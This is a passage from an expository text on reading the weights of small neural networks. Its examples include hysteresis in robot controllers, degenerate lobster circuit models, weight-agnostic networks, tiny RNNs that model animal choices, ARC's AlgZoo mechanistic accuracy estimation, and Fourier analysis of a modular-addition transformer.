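where s is the logistic curve, the usual sigmoid. If x stays constant, the unit comes to rest when h = s(wh + x). The number of resting values depends on how steeply the right-hand side rises as h increases. The slope of the logistic curve is s(1 − s), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when s is 1/2, so the right-hand side never rises faster than w/4 times as fast as h.

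If w is positive and no more than 4, the right-hand side never rises faster than h, so each input has exactly one resting value. When w exceeds 4, some inputs have three. The middle one is unstable because the right-hand side has a slope greater than 1 there, so a small displacement grows at every step. The other two are stable, and the unit's history determines which one it settles on.

With w = 6, two stable values exist for any x between about −3.42 and −2.58. If x rises slowly from −4 to −2 and then falls again, the unit behaves like this:

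| Input x | Resting value of the unit |
|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 |
| −3 | 0.07 |
| −2 | 0.98 |
| −3 | 0.93 |
| −4 | 0.02 |

An input of −3 produces 0.07 when the input is rising and 0.93 when it is falling. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and some thermostats use it to avoid switching on and off every few seconds.

Many robot controllers use the tanh curve, which runs from −1 to 1 and has a maximum slope of 1, so its threshold is w = 1. Above the threshold, the range of inputs with two stable states has a width of 2[√(w² − w) − artanh √(1 − 1/w)]:

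| Self-weight (tanh unit) | Width of the hysteresis range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 2.61 |

Doubling the self-weight from 1.5 to 3 makes the range about six times as wide. To interpret a feedback weight, a reader has to know the activation function, the threshold it sets, and how far the weight is beyond that threshold.

### Turning out of a corner

A robot that turns away from the nearest obstacle can get stuck in a corner. Turning away from the left wall brings it closer to the right wall, which makes it turn back. To escape, it has to keep turning in one direction after the sensor readings that started the turn have changed.

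In 2002, Martin Hülse and Frank Pasemann analysed a small network that controls the Khepera, a miniature robot with two wheels. *Evolved Neurodynamics for Robot Control* (Pasemann, Hülse and Zahedi, 2003) describes the network and a simplified version of it. An evolutionary algorithm produced the network by adding and removing connections and randomly changing their weights, but it could not add hidden units. The score rewarded forward motion of the wheels and penalized curving, and a collision ended the trial. The network's two inputs were the average readings of the three left and the three right proximity sensors at the front, and its two outputs each controlled one motor.

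All the successful networks had similar connections. The printed example has only eight weights. Each motor unit excites itself, with weights of 1.46 and 3.19, and inhibits the other. Pasemann and colleagues interpreted the self-connections by comparing them with the threshold of 1, which both exceed. The two inhibitory connections form another loop, which also reinforces itself because the product of two negative weights is positive. This loop is strong enough to produce hysteresis of its own.

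The engineers then drew a simpler, symmetric controller by hand. It has six connections and three different weights: 2 from each motor unit to itself, −3.5 between the motor units, and −7 from each sensor input to one motor unit. Allowing for a misprint, their general recipe is a self-weight above 1, inhibition between the motor units about twice as strong as the self-weight, and sensor weights about four times as strong as the self-weight.

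The controller's inputs run from −1 when nothing is near to 1 when an obstacle is very close. For the robot to turn away, each sensor has to act on the motor on the opposite side. When the robot is driving forward, both motor outputs are near 1. If an obstacle then appears on the left, the right motor unit receives −3.5 − 7I in addition to its own feedback, where I is the left sensor reading. By the hysteresis formula, a tanh unit with a self-weight of 2 switches state at about −0.53 and +0.53, so the right motor reverses when I rises above −0.42 and goes forward again only when I falls below −0.58. Between these values, the robot continues any turn it has already started.

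In a corner, the sensors on both sides may give the same reading. If the robot is already turning, with one motor at 1 and the other at −1, the mutual inhibition adds 3.5 to the forward motor's input and subtracts 3.5 from the reversed motor's. The turn then continues for any shared reading between −0.58 and 0.58, a range more than seven times as wide as for a single obstacle. Above 0.58, both motors reverse and the robot backs away. This agrees with Pasemann and colleagues, who attribute the turning angle at ordinary obstacles to the self-connections and the escape from sharp corners to the wider hysteresis of the inhibitory loop.

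This is a clear example of engineers turning a reading of weights into a design rule, though they didn't rely on the weights alone. In earlier work they had found the essential parts through "lesion" experiments, removing connections and watching the robot. The agreement between evolved networks is also less surprising given that a network with two inputs, two outputs and no hidden units has only eight possible connections.

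### The circuit in later robots

Pasemann and colleagues reused the circuit themselves. They kept its weights fixed, added four inputs from light sensors, and let evolution add units and connections until the robot could find a lamp. After about 300 generations, one solution needed only one extra unit. The robot reached the lamp and then rocked backward and forward in front of it. Recordings from the extra unit helped explain the rocking. The fixed circuit had worked for avoiding obstacles, but it always drove the motors at nearly full speed, so the robot could stay in one place only if its noisy input signals balanced exactly or if it oscillated.

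In *Modular Reactive Neurocontrol for Biologically-Inspired Walking Machines*, Manoonpong, Pasemann and Roth moved the circuit into a four-legged and a six-legged robot. It processed signals from infrared sensors, while separate networks generated the walking rhythm and steered the legs. Because the researchers understood what each module did, they could use the same controller on both robots.

Work on AMOSII, a later six-legged robot, shows that understanding the weights is useful but that a fixed rule has limits. In *Synaptic plasticity in a recurrent neural network for versatile and adaptive behaviors*, Grinke, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2015) set the weights by hand to 2.4 for the self-connections, −3.5 for the inhibition and 4.7 for the sensors. They chose 2.4 because a stronger self-connection widens the hysteresis and makes the robot turn further. The formula above gives a width of 1.66,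 or 0.35 in units of the sensor reading, compared with 0.15 for the hand-drawn Khepera controller. *Leg-body coordination strategies for obstacle avoidance and narrow space navigation* reports the same relationship between feedback weight and turning angle in a robot modelled on a millipede.

AMOSII escaped from simple dead ends but got stuck in sharp corners and narrow passages. The hysteresis worked as intended there, but the turn ended too early. The second obstacle then triggered a turn in the opposite direction, and the robot went back and forth. Grinke and colleagues had interpreted the circuit correctly, but no single set of weights they tried suited every environment, so they let the weights change as the robot walked.

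The same unit can also filter sound. In *Dynamical Systems in the Sensorimotor Loop*, Hülse, Wischmann and colleagues (2007) used a tanh unit with a self-weight of 2.45, an input weight of 1 and a bias of −0.1. With these values, the unit switches on only when its input exceeds about 0.97. A sound wave that peaks at 1 spends about 8% of each cycle above that level. At 48,000 updates per second, this gives the unit about 13 updates to switch on for a 300 hertz wave, but only about 4 for a 1,000 hertz wave. The unit responds slowly near its threshold, so 4 updates are too few. Hülse and colleagues measured a cutoff at about 300 hertz. You can't tell from the weights alone whether such a unit will steer a robot or filter sound, because that depends on how quickly its input changes.

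In some robots, the weights describe only part of the control loop. Hülse and colleagues describe a ring-shaped robot that rolls by moving five arms, each with its own small network. At the start, each motor command oscillates, although the network has no recurrent connections to produce the oscillation. The motor's current position is an input with a strong negative weight, so the network commands the opposite position. The motor takes time to get there, and by then the command has reversed again. The oscillation depends on motor delay and friction, so an engineer who had only the weights would not know that the arm oscillates.

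Hysteresis does not always belong to an identifiable unit. In *Behavior control in the sensorimotor loop*, a robot called Alice keeps turning in one direction to get out of a narrow corner, much as the Khepera does. *Behavior control in the sensorimotor loop with short-term synaptic dynamics* attributes Alice's two stable states to the six-dimensional hidden layer as a whole and says that no particular component explains them, so there is no single self-weight to compare with a threshold.

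### Principles shared by evolved walking circuits

Obstacle avoidance can depend on a network settling into the right state, but walking needs a network whose activity keeps changing. A central pattern generator (CPG) is a circuit that produces a repeating signal, such as the alternating commands that lift and swing a leg. In *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, Beer, Chiel and Gallagher (1999) evolved three populations of these circuits, with three, four or five neurons, to move a simulated body. They then looked for principles that held across the populations.

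The circuits varied greatly in their connections and parameters, so a list of typical weights would not have been very informative. The researchers instead described the circuits in terms of dynamical modules, which are groups of neurons that change state together while the others stay roughly constant. They could divide the ten best circuits of each size into these modules. Each module had more than one stable state, and the walking rhythm was a closed chain in which a change in one module made the current state of the next unstable.

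A circuit of two hysteresis units illustrates such a chain. Suppose unit A excites unit B, and B inhibits A. When A switches on, it pushes B above its upper threshold. B then switches on and pushes A below its lower threshold, so A switches off. Without A's excitation, B also switches off, which lets A switch on again. Many combinations of weights produce this sequence, as long as each push is strong enough to cross the next threshold.

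Beer and colleagues also found that circuits with more interneurons, the neurons that don't drive the leg directly, walked better. Modules with a single dimension were common, and some had a specific function. In many circuits the division into modules changed during the walking cycle, so a neuron could belong to one group at the start of a step and another later. Relating any of this to walking also required analyzing the simulated body.

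They attributed the combination of shared principles and varied parameters to degeneracy, meaning that many different causes have the same effect. Different weights can produce the same dynamics, different dynamics can produce the same movement, and different movements can earn the same score. They also concluded that, without other constraints, there is no compelling reason to expect circuits to divide into functional parts as the number of interneurons grows. Larger networks may therefore be hard to understand one part at a time, although this conclusion comes from circuits with at most five neurons.

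### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured how much the parameters of a small circuit can vary without changing its behaviour. They simulated a circuit from the lobster's nervous system that produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-part pattern that moves part of the stomach. Their model had three neurons, one a pacemaker, and seven synapses, whose strengths play roughly the same role as weights. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving neuron. Two of the neurons had five versions each, and the third had six. They simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 combinations.

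About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the gaps between bursts, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features fell within the normal range. These circuits had very different parameters. They covered all 150 combinations of neurons and, for six of the seven synapses, every strength tested, including zero. Two circuits produced almost the same rhythm even though every conductance the researchers plotted differed at least threefold between them.

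A stricter definition of success didn't remove the variation. The researchers picked one slow, one medium and one fast circuit, and for each they collected all the circuits that matched it to within 10% on every feature. The groups had between 207 and 633 circuits, and within them the strengths of most synapses still covered the whole range.

A rule read from one network may therefore be one solution among many. Someone who found a strong synapse from the pacemaker in a single lobster circuit might conclude that the rhythm depended on it, even though thousands of other circuits work without it. The earlier example of the two thermometers showed the same ambiguity in a linear controller, where it arose because the inputs always agreed. In the lobster model, it arises because parts of the circuit compensate for one another.

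Comparing many solutions can reveal design rules that a single solution can't. For example, the synapse from the LP neuron to the PY neuron exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits and never exceeded 30. The whole population therefore supports the rule of keeping this connection weak, and the same synapse is weak in real lobsters. The pacemaker's own period also largely determined the speed of the rhythm. Retraining an artificial network and trusting only the patterns that recur is a similar way of comparing solutions.

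Biologists disagree about what the simulations imply for real animals. *Models Wagging the Dog* questions whether nervous systems are built with such varied parameters and whether a database of models can settle the matter. Readers of artificial networks need only know that the alternative solutions exist. It matters more to them that Prinz and colleagues tried every point on a grid, whereas training may reach some solutions far more often than others.

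*Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (2025) compared recurrent networks with different activation functions on the same tasks. The networks found qualitatively different solutions and responded differently to inputs unlike those used in training. Two controllers with equal scores in a simulator could therefore yield different design rules, and those rules could fail under different conditions.

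### Networks whose weight values hardly matter

If many sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, much of the design may be in the wiring. Gaier and Ha (2019) explored an extreme case in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, searching for networks that worked when every connection had the same weight.

The search began with networks that had only a few connections and no hidden units. The program then randomly inserted a unit into an existing connection, added a connection, or changed a unit's activation function. It tested each network with all connections set to the same weight, using the values −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. Networks with good average scores and few connections were the most likely to produce the next generation. In one-fifth of the rankings, the program used the average score and the score at the network's best weight, ignoring the number of connections.

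Gaier and Ha tested the results on three simulated tasks: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart and balancing it, walking on two legs, and driving a racing car. The average scores were:

| Task | Each weight random | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Each weight tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole swing-up | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Two-legged walking | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Car racing | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |

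A conventional network scored 7 on the pole swing-up task with a random shared weight and 918 after tuning. The best weight-agnostic networks had 52 connections for the pole, 210 for the walker and 245 for the car. A leading conventional controller for the walker had 2,804 connections.

The first column shows that the weights have some effect. Gaier and Ha say that their size is not critical, but their consistency is, especially in sign. This may be because a signal that crosses two connections with a shared weight w has a path weight of w², which is positive whether w is 2 or −2. If the two weights have independent random signs, the path weight is negative half the time. The search also had to test a range of values. When Gaier and Ha searched with a single weight such as 0.7, they got better networks more quickly, but these failed completely at 0.6.

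All the connections in a weight-agnostic network share one weight, so Gaier and Ha read the wiring diagram and the activation functions instead. In the pole controller, the cart's position passes through three units that reverse its sign, so the force pushes the cart back towards the centre. The pole's rotation speed passes through a Gaussian function, which peaks at zero. A motionless pole therefore produces a strong push on the cart.

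Gaier and Ha describe how the two parts interact. The push moves the cart toward the edge of the track, and the centring force begins to slow it. This change in acceleration swings the pole, and the pole's motion weakens the signal from the Gaussian unit. With less outward force, the cart slows further, which swings the pole more. The push soon disappears, the cart snaps back toward the centre, and the pole swings up. If the pole falls, the sequence starts again.

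The history of the search partly supports this account. Networks from generation 8 performed badly with nearly every weight. By generation 32 both connections were present, and the controller could centre the cart and swing the pole up. By generation 128 it had extra structure and could keep the pole balanced. Removing the Gaussian unit from the finished network would test the account more directly. Gaier and Ha chose simpler networks than the best ones for the paper's opening illustration, partly for readability, and found that much of the complexity in the best networks added little to the score.

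An engineer could rebuild the centring and swing-up mechanism without knowing any exact weights, which makes it a better candidate for a design rule than a mechanism that works only at a weight of 0.7. But finding it took a search designed to produce networks that tolerate changes in their weights, which ordinary training does not require.

### Tiny networks that predict animal choices

Small recurrent networks can also model how animals make decisions. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained networks to predict an individual animal's next choice from its previous choices and rewards. In the simplest task, a monkey or mouse chooses between two options, one of which yields a reward more often, and the better option occasionally changes without warning.

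The networks usually had one to four gated recurrent units, which learn how much of their old value to keep at each step. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, while a typical hand-written model of choice has 2 to 10. Ji-An and colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 such models on choices withheld from training. The small networks predicted the animals' choices better on every dataset, though some improvements were modest. Two units worked best for the monkeys and four for mice performing a more complicated task.

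Because of the extra parameters, a network needed between 500 and 3,000 choices from one animal before it outperformed the hand-written models. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this requirement by distillation, training a large network on many animals and then a tiny one to match its predictions for a single animal. For one mouse, 350 choices were then enough. People made only 150 to 200 choices each and did more complicated tasks, and networks with 5 to 20 units fitted their behaviour best.

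Ji-An and colleagues didn't interpret the weights. They plotted how the network's state changed after each possible event. For a one-unit network choosing between options A₁ and A₂, the state can be expressed as a single number:

L = log(P(A₁) / P(A₂))

When L is 0, the network gives both options the same probability. When L is 2.2, it gives A₁ a probability of about 90%. On each trial, the animal chooses one of the two options and is either rewarded or not, so there are four possible outcomes. Four curves, one for each outcome, that show the change in L at every value of L therefore describe all the network's behaviour. A curve crosses zero at the value of L where its outcome leaves the preference unchanged, just as the hysteresis unit comes to rest where h = s(wh + x).

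In the plot for one monkey, unrewarded choices moved L toward 0, which represents indifference, whereas a hand-written Bayesian model would have treated a missing reward as evidence for the other option. The curves also bent in ways that none of the hand-written models allowed, so the monkey's learning rate depended on how strong its preference already was.

Ji-An and colleagues found a more specific rule in a two-unit network. In standard models with forgetting, an option's value drifts toward zero. In the network, the value of an unrewarded choice drifted toward the value of the other option. For example, if the chosen option has a value of 0.8, the other has a value of 0.3, and the drift covers one-fifth of the distance, the standard rule reduces 0.8 to 0.64, while the new rule reduces it to 0.70. Ji-An and colleagues added this "drift-to-the-other" rule to a hand-written model, which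 then outperformed the version with ordinary forgetting and nearly matched the network. They tested the short equation they had extracted by using it in place of the network, much as Yin and colleagues did with their arbiter.

The researchers also addressed the problem of multiple solutions. Networks trained on different parts of an animal's data made consistent predictions. The tiny networks also predicted the choices of artificial agents with known strategies as well as the true models did, and the best network had the same number of changing variables as the agent. Comparing the dynamics of two networks also avoids treating them as different merely because their weights differ.

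The method depends more on the number of changing variables than on parameters. One variable can be plotted on a line and two on a plane. For networks with more variables, Ji-An and colleagues used a linear regression to approximate how each preference affected the next. The regression is easier to read but can hide curves like those in the monkey's plot. They also warn that gated recurrent units may restrict the dynamics that a very small network can represent.

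The plots work on networks trained to earn rewards as well as on models of animals. Earlier researchers had concluded from an artificial agent's behaviour in a two-stage choice task that it planned with a learned model of the task. When Ji-An and colleagues trained such an agent and plotted its preferences, the curves looked much more like those of a Bayesian model that infers which option is currently better. The match was close but not exact, because the agent's response to the same outcome at a given preference varied with earlier choices and rewards, while the Bayesian model's response does not.

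## Attempts to explain tiny networks completely

The curves that Ji-An and colleagues plotted describe everything a one-unit network does, but they don't provide a derivation of its accuracy. AlgZoo, which sets this harder task, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers (networks built around attention) with 8 to 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple problems. ARC has spent longest on a family of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Positions start at 0, so the correct answer for the list 3, 5, 2 is 0.

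This task doesn't require a neural network, since a short program that remembers the two largest numbers so far and their positions never makes a mistake. Such a simple task is useful because the right answer is always known, which leaves only the questions of how these particular weights produce it and how often they fail.

All the networks in the family start with a hidden state of zero, have no biases, and read one number x_t at each step:

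h_{t+1} = relu(W_h h_t + W_x x_t)

After the last number, the network computes one score for each position, W_o h_n, and the highest score wins. With d hidden units and n numbers in the list, W_x has d weights, W_h has d² and W_o has nd. ARC analysed three networks, testing each on numbers from a standard normal distribution, and also built improved versions by hand:

| Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of the hand-built version |
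|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | About 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 hidden units |

### Estimating accuracy without sampling

The easy way to estimate a network's accuracy is to run it on random lists and count the correct answers. If the true accuracy is p, the typical error in the estimate after N runs is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, this error is about 2 percentage points after 100 runs and 0.2 after 10,000.

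A mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's structure. It may also use the network's outputs on some inputs, but it can't assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an extreme example. Suppose a rough analysis predicts that a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. The sampling estimate of the average would be 1. The mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because there is not yet a structural reason to expect an output of 1 on the other inputs.

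This makes sense mainly when the event is rare. Suppose a system fails only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Failures then occur once in 10¹⁸ inputs, and no one could find their rate by running the system. An analyst who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results.

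In one of its two tests of mechanistic estimates, ARC compares their squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC adds noise to the network's weights and averages the error over many noisy versions.

The other is surprise accounting, which counts the facts an explanation relies on together with whatever it leaves unexplained. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* demonstrates the method on a circuit of logic gates that has eight yes-or-no inputs and always outputs "true". With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have produced either output, so the surprise is 256 bits. The explanation begins with the fact that the final gate is an OR gate, which adds 1 bit because it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random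 inputs, so the surprise of each result falls to log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits, and the total, including the 1 bit for the gate, falls to 107.25 bits.

The total drops much further once someone sees that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. Establishing this takes 15 bits for the pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the pairs of AND and OR gates, plus the 1 bit already counted. Since "this or not this" is always true, nothing remains to explain, and the total is 23 bits. A table listing all 256 answers would also explain the circuit, but it would take far more bits. ARC accepts a table only where no shorter explanation exists, as might happen with a network that has memorized facts.

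Mathematical proof is an even stricter standard. A proof must allow for the worst possible interaction between the parts of a network, even if their interactions are incidental. Other researchers proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer that outputs the largest of several numbers. Checking every input gave the tightest bound but required the longest proof, and shorter proofs gave looser bounds. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, later analysed the same model by approximating the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, the resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds.

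### A complete account of ten parameters

The smallest of the three networks takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and must identify the smaller one. ARC began by rescaling the hidden units so that the input weights became exactly +1 and −1. Rescaling ReLU units doesn't change the network's outputs if the weights between hidden units are adjusted to match, so this step adds no surprise.

The two hidden units, u and v, then update as follows:

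u ← relu(x − p·u + q·v)

v ← relu(−x + r·u − s·v)

In the trained network, p and s lie between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. The score for position 0 rises with u and falls with v, and the score for position 1 does the opposite.

ARC's hand-built version sets p, q, r and s to 1 and the output weights to +1 or −1. Given the list 3, 5, its two sums after the first number are 3 and −3, so the hidden state is (3, 0). At the next step the sums are 5 − 3 = 2 and −5 + 3 = −2, so the hidden state becomes (2, 0). The scores are 2 − 0 = 2 for position 0 and −2 + 0 = −2 for position 1, so the network correctly chooses position 0.

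A ReLU can't output a negative value, so unit u stores the first number if it is positive, and unit v stores its absolute value if it is negative. In both cases the recurrent weights then subtract the first number from the second. The final scores are always x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so the hand-built network is right on every pair of unequal numbers.

The trained weights follow the same plan less exactly. Let D be the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0, so that D should be negative when x₁ is the larger number. Write A and B for the combined strength of the output weights on u and v. When the first number is positive, there are three cases:

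| Second number | Units on at the end | D |
|---|---|---|
| Above r·x₀ | u only | A·p·x₀ − A·x₁ |
| Between p·x₀ and r·x₀ | Both | (A·p + B·r)·x₀ − (A + B)·x₁ |
| Below p·x₀ | v only | B·r·x₀ − B·x₁ |

In the top row, x₁ is larger than x₀ and D is always negative, while in the bottom row x₁ is smaller and D is always positive. The network can make errors only in the middle row, and to avoid them all, A·p + B·r must equal A + B. Training made the two coefficients equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. Three similar cases cover negative first numbers, for six linear regions in all.

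The error rate can be calculated from geometry. In the middle regions, the network should change its answer along the line x₀ = x₁, which has a slope of 1, but it does so along a line with a slope of about 1 ± 1/2,048. Near a slope of 1, a small change in slope tilts a line by half that amount in radians, so the network's line is off by about 1/4,096 of a radian. There are two such regions, one on each side of the origin, and pairs of normally distributed numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from it. The network therefore errs on a share of pairs equal to 2 × (1/4,096) ÷ 2π, or about 1 in 13,000. ARC found that this was very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

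The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients nearly match in the two middle regions (11 bits each) | 22 |

The third line may count something twice. In the top row of the earlier table, the coefficients are A·p and A, so which one is larger depends only on whether p is below 1, and the second line already counts that. Removing the repetition would bring the total to 36 bits. Either total leads to the same conclusion, because ARC's argument for completeness is approximate. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the amount of optimization in training, since training probably had to make those coefficients almost equal, but it did not measure that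 amount.

### Why checking every region stops working

The explanation of the ten-parameter network is close to brute force, since it goes through all six regions. Within a region, the same units are on at every step, so the network is linear. Going from one input number to two raised the number of regions from two (positive and negative) to six. If every further number also tripled the number of regions, a two-unit network reading ten numbers would have 2 × 3⁹ = 39,366 of them. The actual factor depends on the weights and can be much larger with more units.

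A computer could easily check 39,366 regions, but the result would explain little. That two-unit network would have only 26 parameters, or 832 bits if each is stored as a 32-bit number. Training can't put more bits of optimization into a network than its weights contain. Even at one bit per region, the account would be about 47 times as long as the weights it was meant to explain.

The 432-parameter network has 16 units, each of which is on or off at each of ten steps, giving 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. Nearly all of these are impossible. At the first step, for example, only two of the 65,536 patterns can occur, because the first number can only be positive or negative. Even so, ARC regards the region-by-region approach as hopeless at this depth, as an explanation and as a way to compete with sampling.

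Symmetry can postpone the problem by reducing the number of cases to analyse. In the hand-built two-unit network, reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the two hidden units, so an analysis of inputs whose first number is positive also covers those whose first number is negative. ARC used approximate symmetries to analyse the 32-parameter network, which already had too many regions for a satisfying brute-force account. Because these symmetries were only approximate, ARC could either ignore the small differences or use extra computation to account for them, and it made this choice differently in two estimates. Both were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands this network fully, but is less sure than it was about the smaller one.

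### What could be read in the 432-parameter network

With 16 hidden units, ARC looked instead for small groups of units that receive almost nothing from the rest of the network. After rescaling, five units turned out to have input and recurrent weights close to 1, −1 or 0. Rounding these weights gives simple update rules, in which every value on the right comes from the previous step:

- unit 2 ← relu(unit 2 + unit 4)
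- unit 4 ← relu(x − unit 2 − unit 4)
- unit 6 ← relu(unit 2 − x)
- unit 7 ← relu(unit 2 + unit 4 − x)
- unit 1 ← relu(unit 2 + unit 4 + unit 6 − unit 7 − x)

For a list that begins 3, 5, 2, they produce these values:

| Number just read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Units 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far (or zero, if every number has been negative). Unit 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. Adding the latest number to unit 7 also gives the maximum (3 + 2 = 5).

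Adding the latest number to either of the other two units gives the maximum with one number left out. For unit 6, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which is the maximum without the 5. For unit 1, the sum is still 5, because the number left out is the 3. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because omitting a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC extended the pattern to all ten positions in a hand-built network with 22 hidden units, which reached 99% accuracy.

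The account doesn't cover the other 11 units. Most of them have dense connections, with no small group that can be studied separately, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in the hand-built one. Rounding also introduces errors, because the real weights are only near 1, −1 and 0, and these errors become more significant in units that depend on several others.

ARC calls the explanation incomplete mainly because it doesn't yield an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. The leave-one-out maxima show how a network could find the second-largest number, but not why this one fails on 4.7% of lists when a network built on the same idea fails on 1%.

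### Replies to the challenge

ARC invited other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling. Several people responded with partial explanations. One reader found a linear formula that closely fitted the signals reaching units 1, 6, 7 and 8. It uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest occurred. The reader had only a partial idea of how the weights produced this pattern and had not looked at the other units.

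Martin Keane went further by setting every number except the largest two to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100%. On these inputs, the hidden state moves along a spiral at each step, and the output weights convert the angle it has reached into a position. An adjustment about a quarter of the size helps distinguish whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Keane also worked out which units are on at each step. Once those are known, each step is linear, so one can multiply the steps into a single matrix for each pair of positions.

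This covers much more of the network than the five units ARC had read, which was necessary because removing almost any unit hurt accuracy. But the simplified inputs remove the network's mistakes. If the network is always right when only two numbers are present, its errors must depend on the other eight, and an account that leaves those out can't predict an accuracy of 95.3%. Keane also found much of the pattern by observing the network as it ran, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce it from the weights.

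Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026) is a similar puzzle about a transformer with 9,600 parameters that counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten. Entrants had to submit a clear written explanation of the transformer's algorithm, supported by plots, but could succeed without predicting how often the network fails.

ARC itself has turned to untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that estimates the average output of a network with random weights without running the network, by tracking an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, which have about 328,000 weights, the method was more accurate than sampling across a wide range of amounts of computation, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations to reach the same error.

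ARC's method can make better predictions than sampling about a random network hundreds of times larger than the trained one on which it fails, so the number of weights is not the main obstacle. In a wide random network, each unit's input is a sum of many unrelated terms. This sum is close to normally distributed, and the method only has to track small departures from that distribution. Training creates specific dependencies that can matter far more, and ARC doesn't yet have a way to find and track them.

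ARC then launched a public contest to improve the method. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives a closing date of 17 October 2026 and specifies networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, again with random weights. When ARC announced the contest, it still described good estimation methods for trained networks as a challenge "even for tiny models".

### Two algorithms for modular addition

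The best-known attempt to explain a small network completely involves a network much larger than any in AlgZoo. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. A clock adds hours modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. By its published dimensions, the network has more than 200,000 weights. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and memorized them early, but learned to answer the rest only much later. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

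The trained network places each number on a circle and adds angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents an input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

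With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 and the correct answer scores 1, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores only 1.40. This is mainly because the circle with k = 35 places the wrong answer almost opposite the correct one, and the circle with k = 52 places it more than a quarter of a turn away.

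Nanda and colleagues found most of this by using a Fourier transform to split the weights into waves. Ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each circle, account for nearly all of the 57,856 combined weights leading from the hidden units to the answers, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of their overall size. An ordinary heat map would not have revealed the waves, which appear only when someone puts the inputs in numerical order and looks for periodic patterns.

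Experiments supported this interpretation. Removing the five frequencies made the network do no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Replacing the network's scores with the five-term formula also reduced the loss, the measure of error used in training, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the scores, and the rest apparently did not help the network's performance.

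A network this large could be described so briefly because the task treats all numbers alike. Raising either input by 1 always moves the answer by 1, so one formula per circle covers every pair. Finding the second-largest number in a list has no comparable symmetry between early and late positions, at least for a network that reads the list in order.

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) studies an even simpler network and derives weights that solve the problem exactly. It describes the result as "complete interpretability", but notes that the trained weights contain a fair amount of noise around the ideal waves. A mechanistic estimate of accuracy would have to account for that noise.

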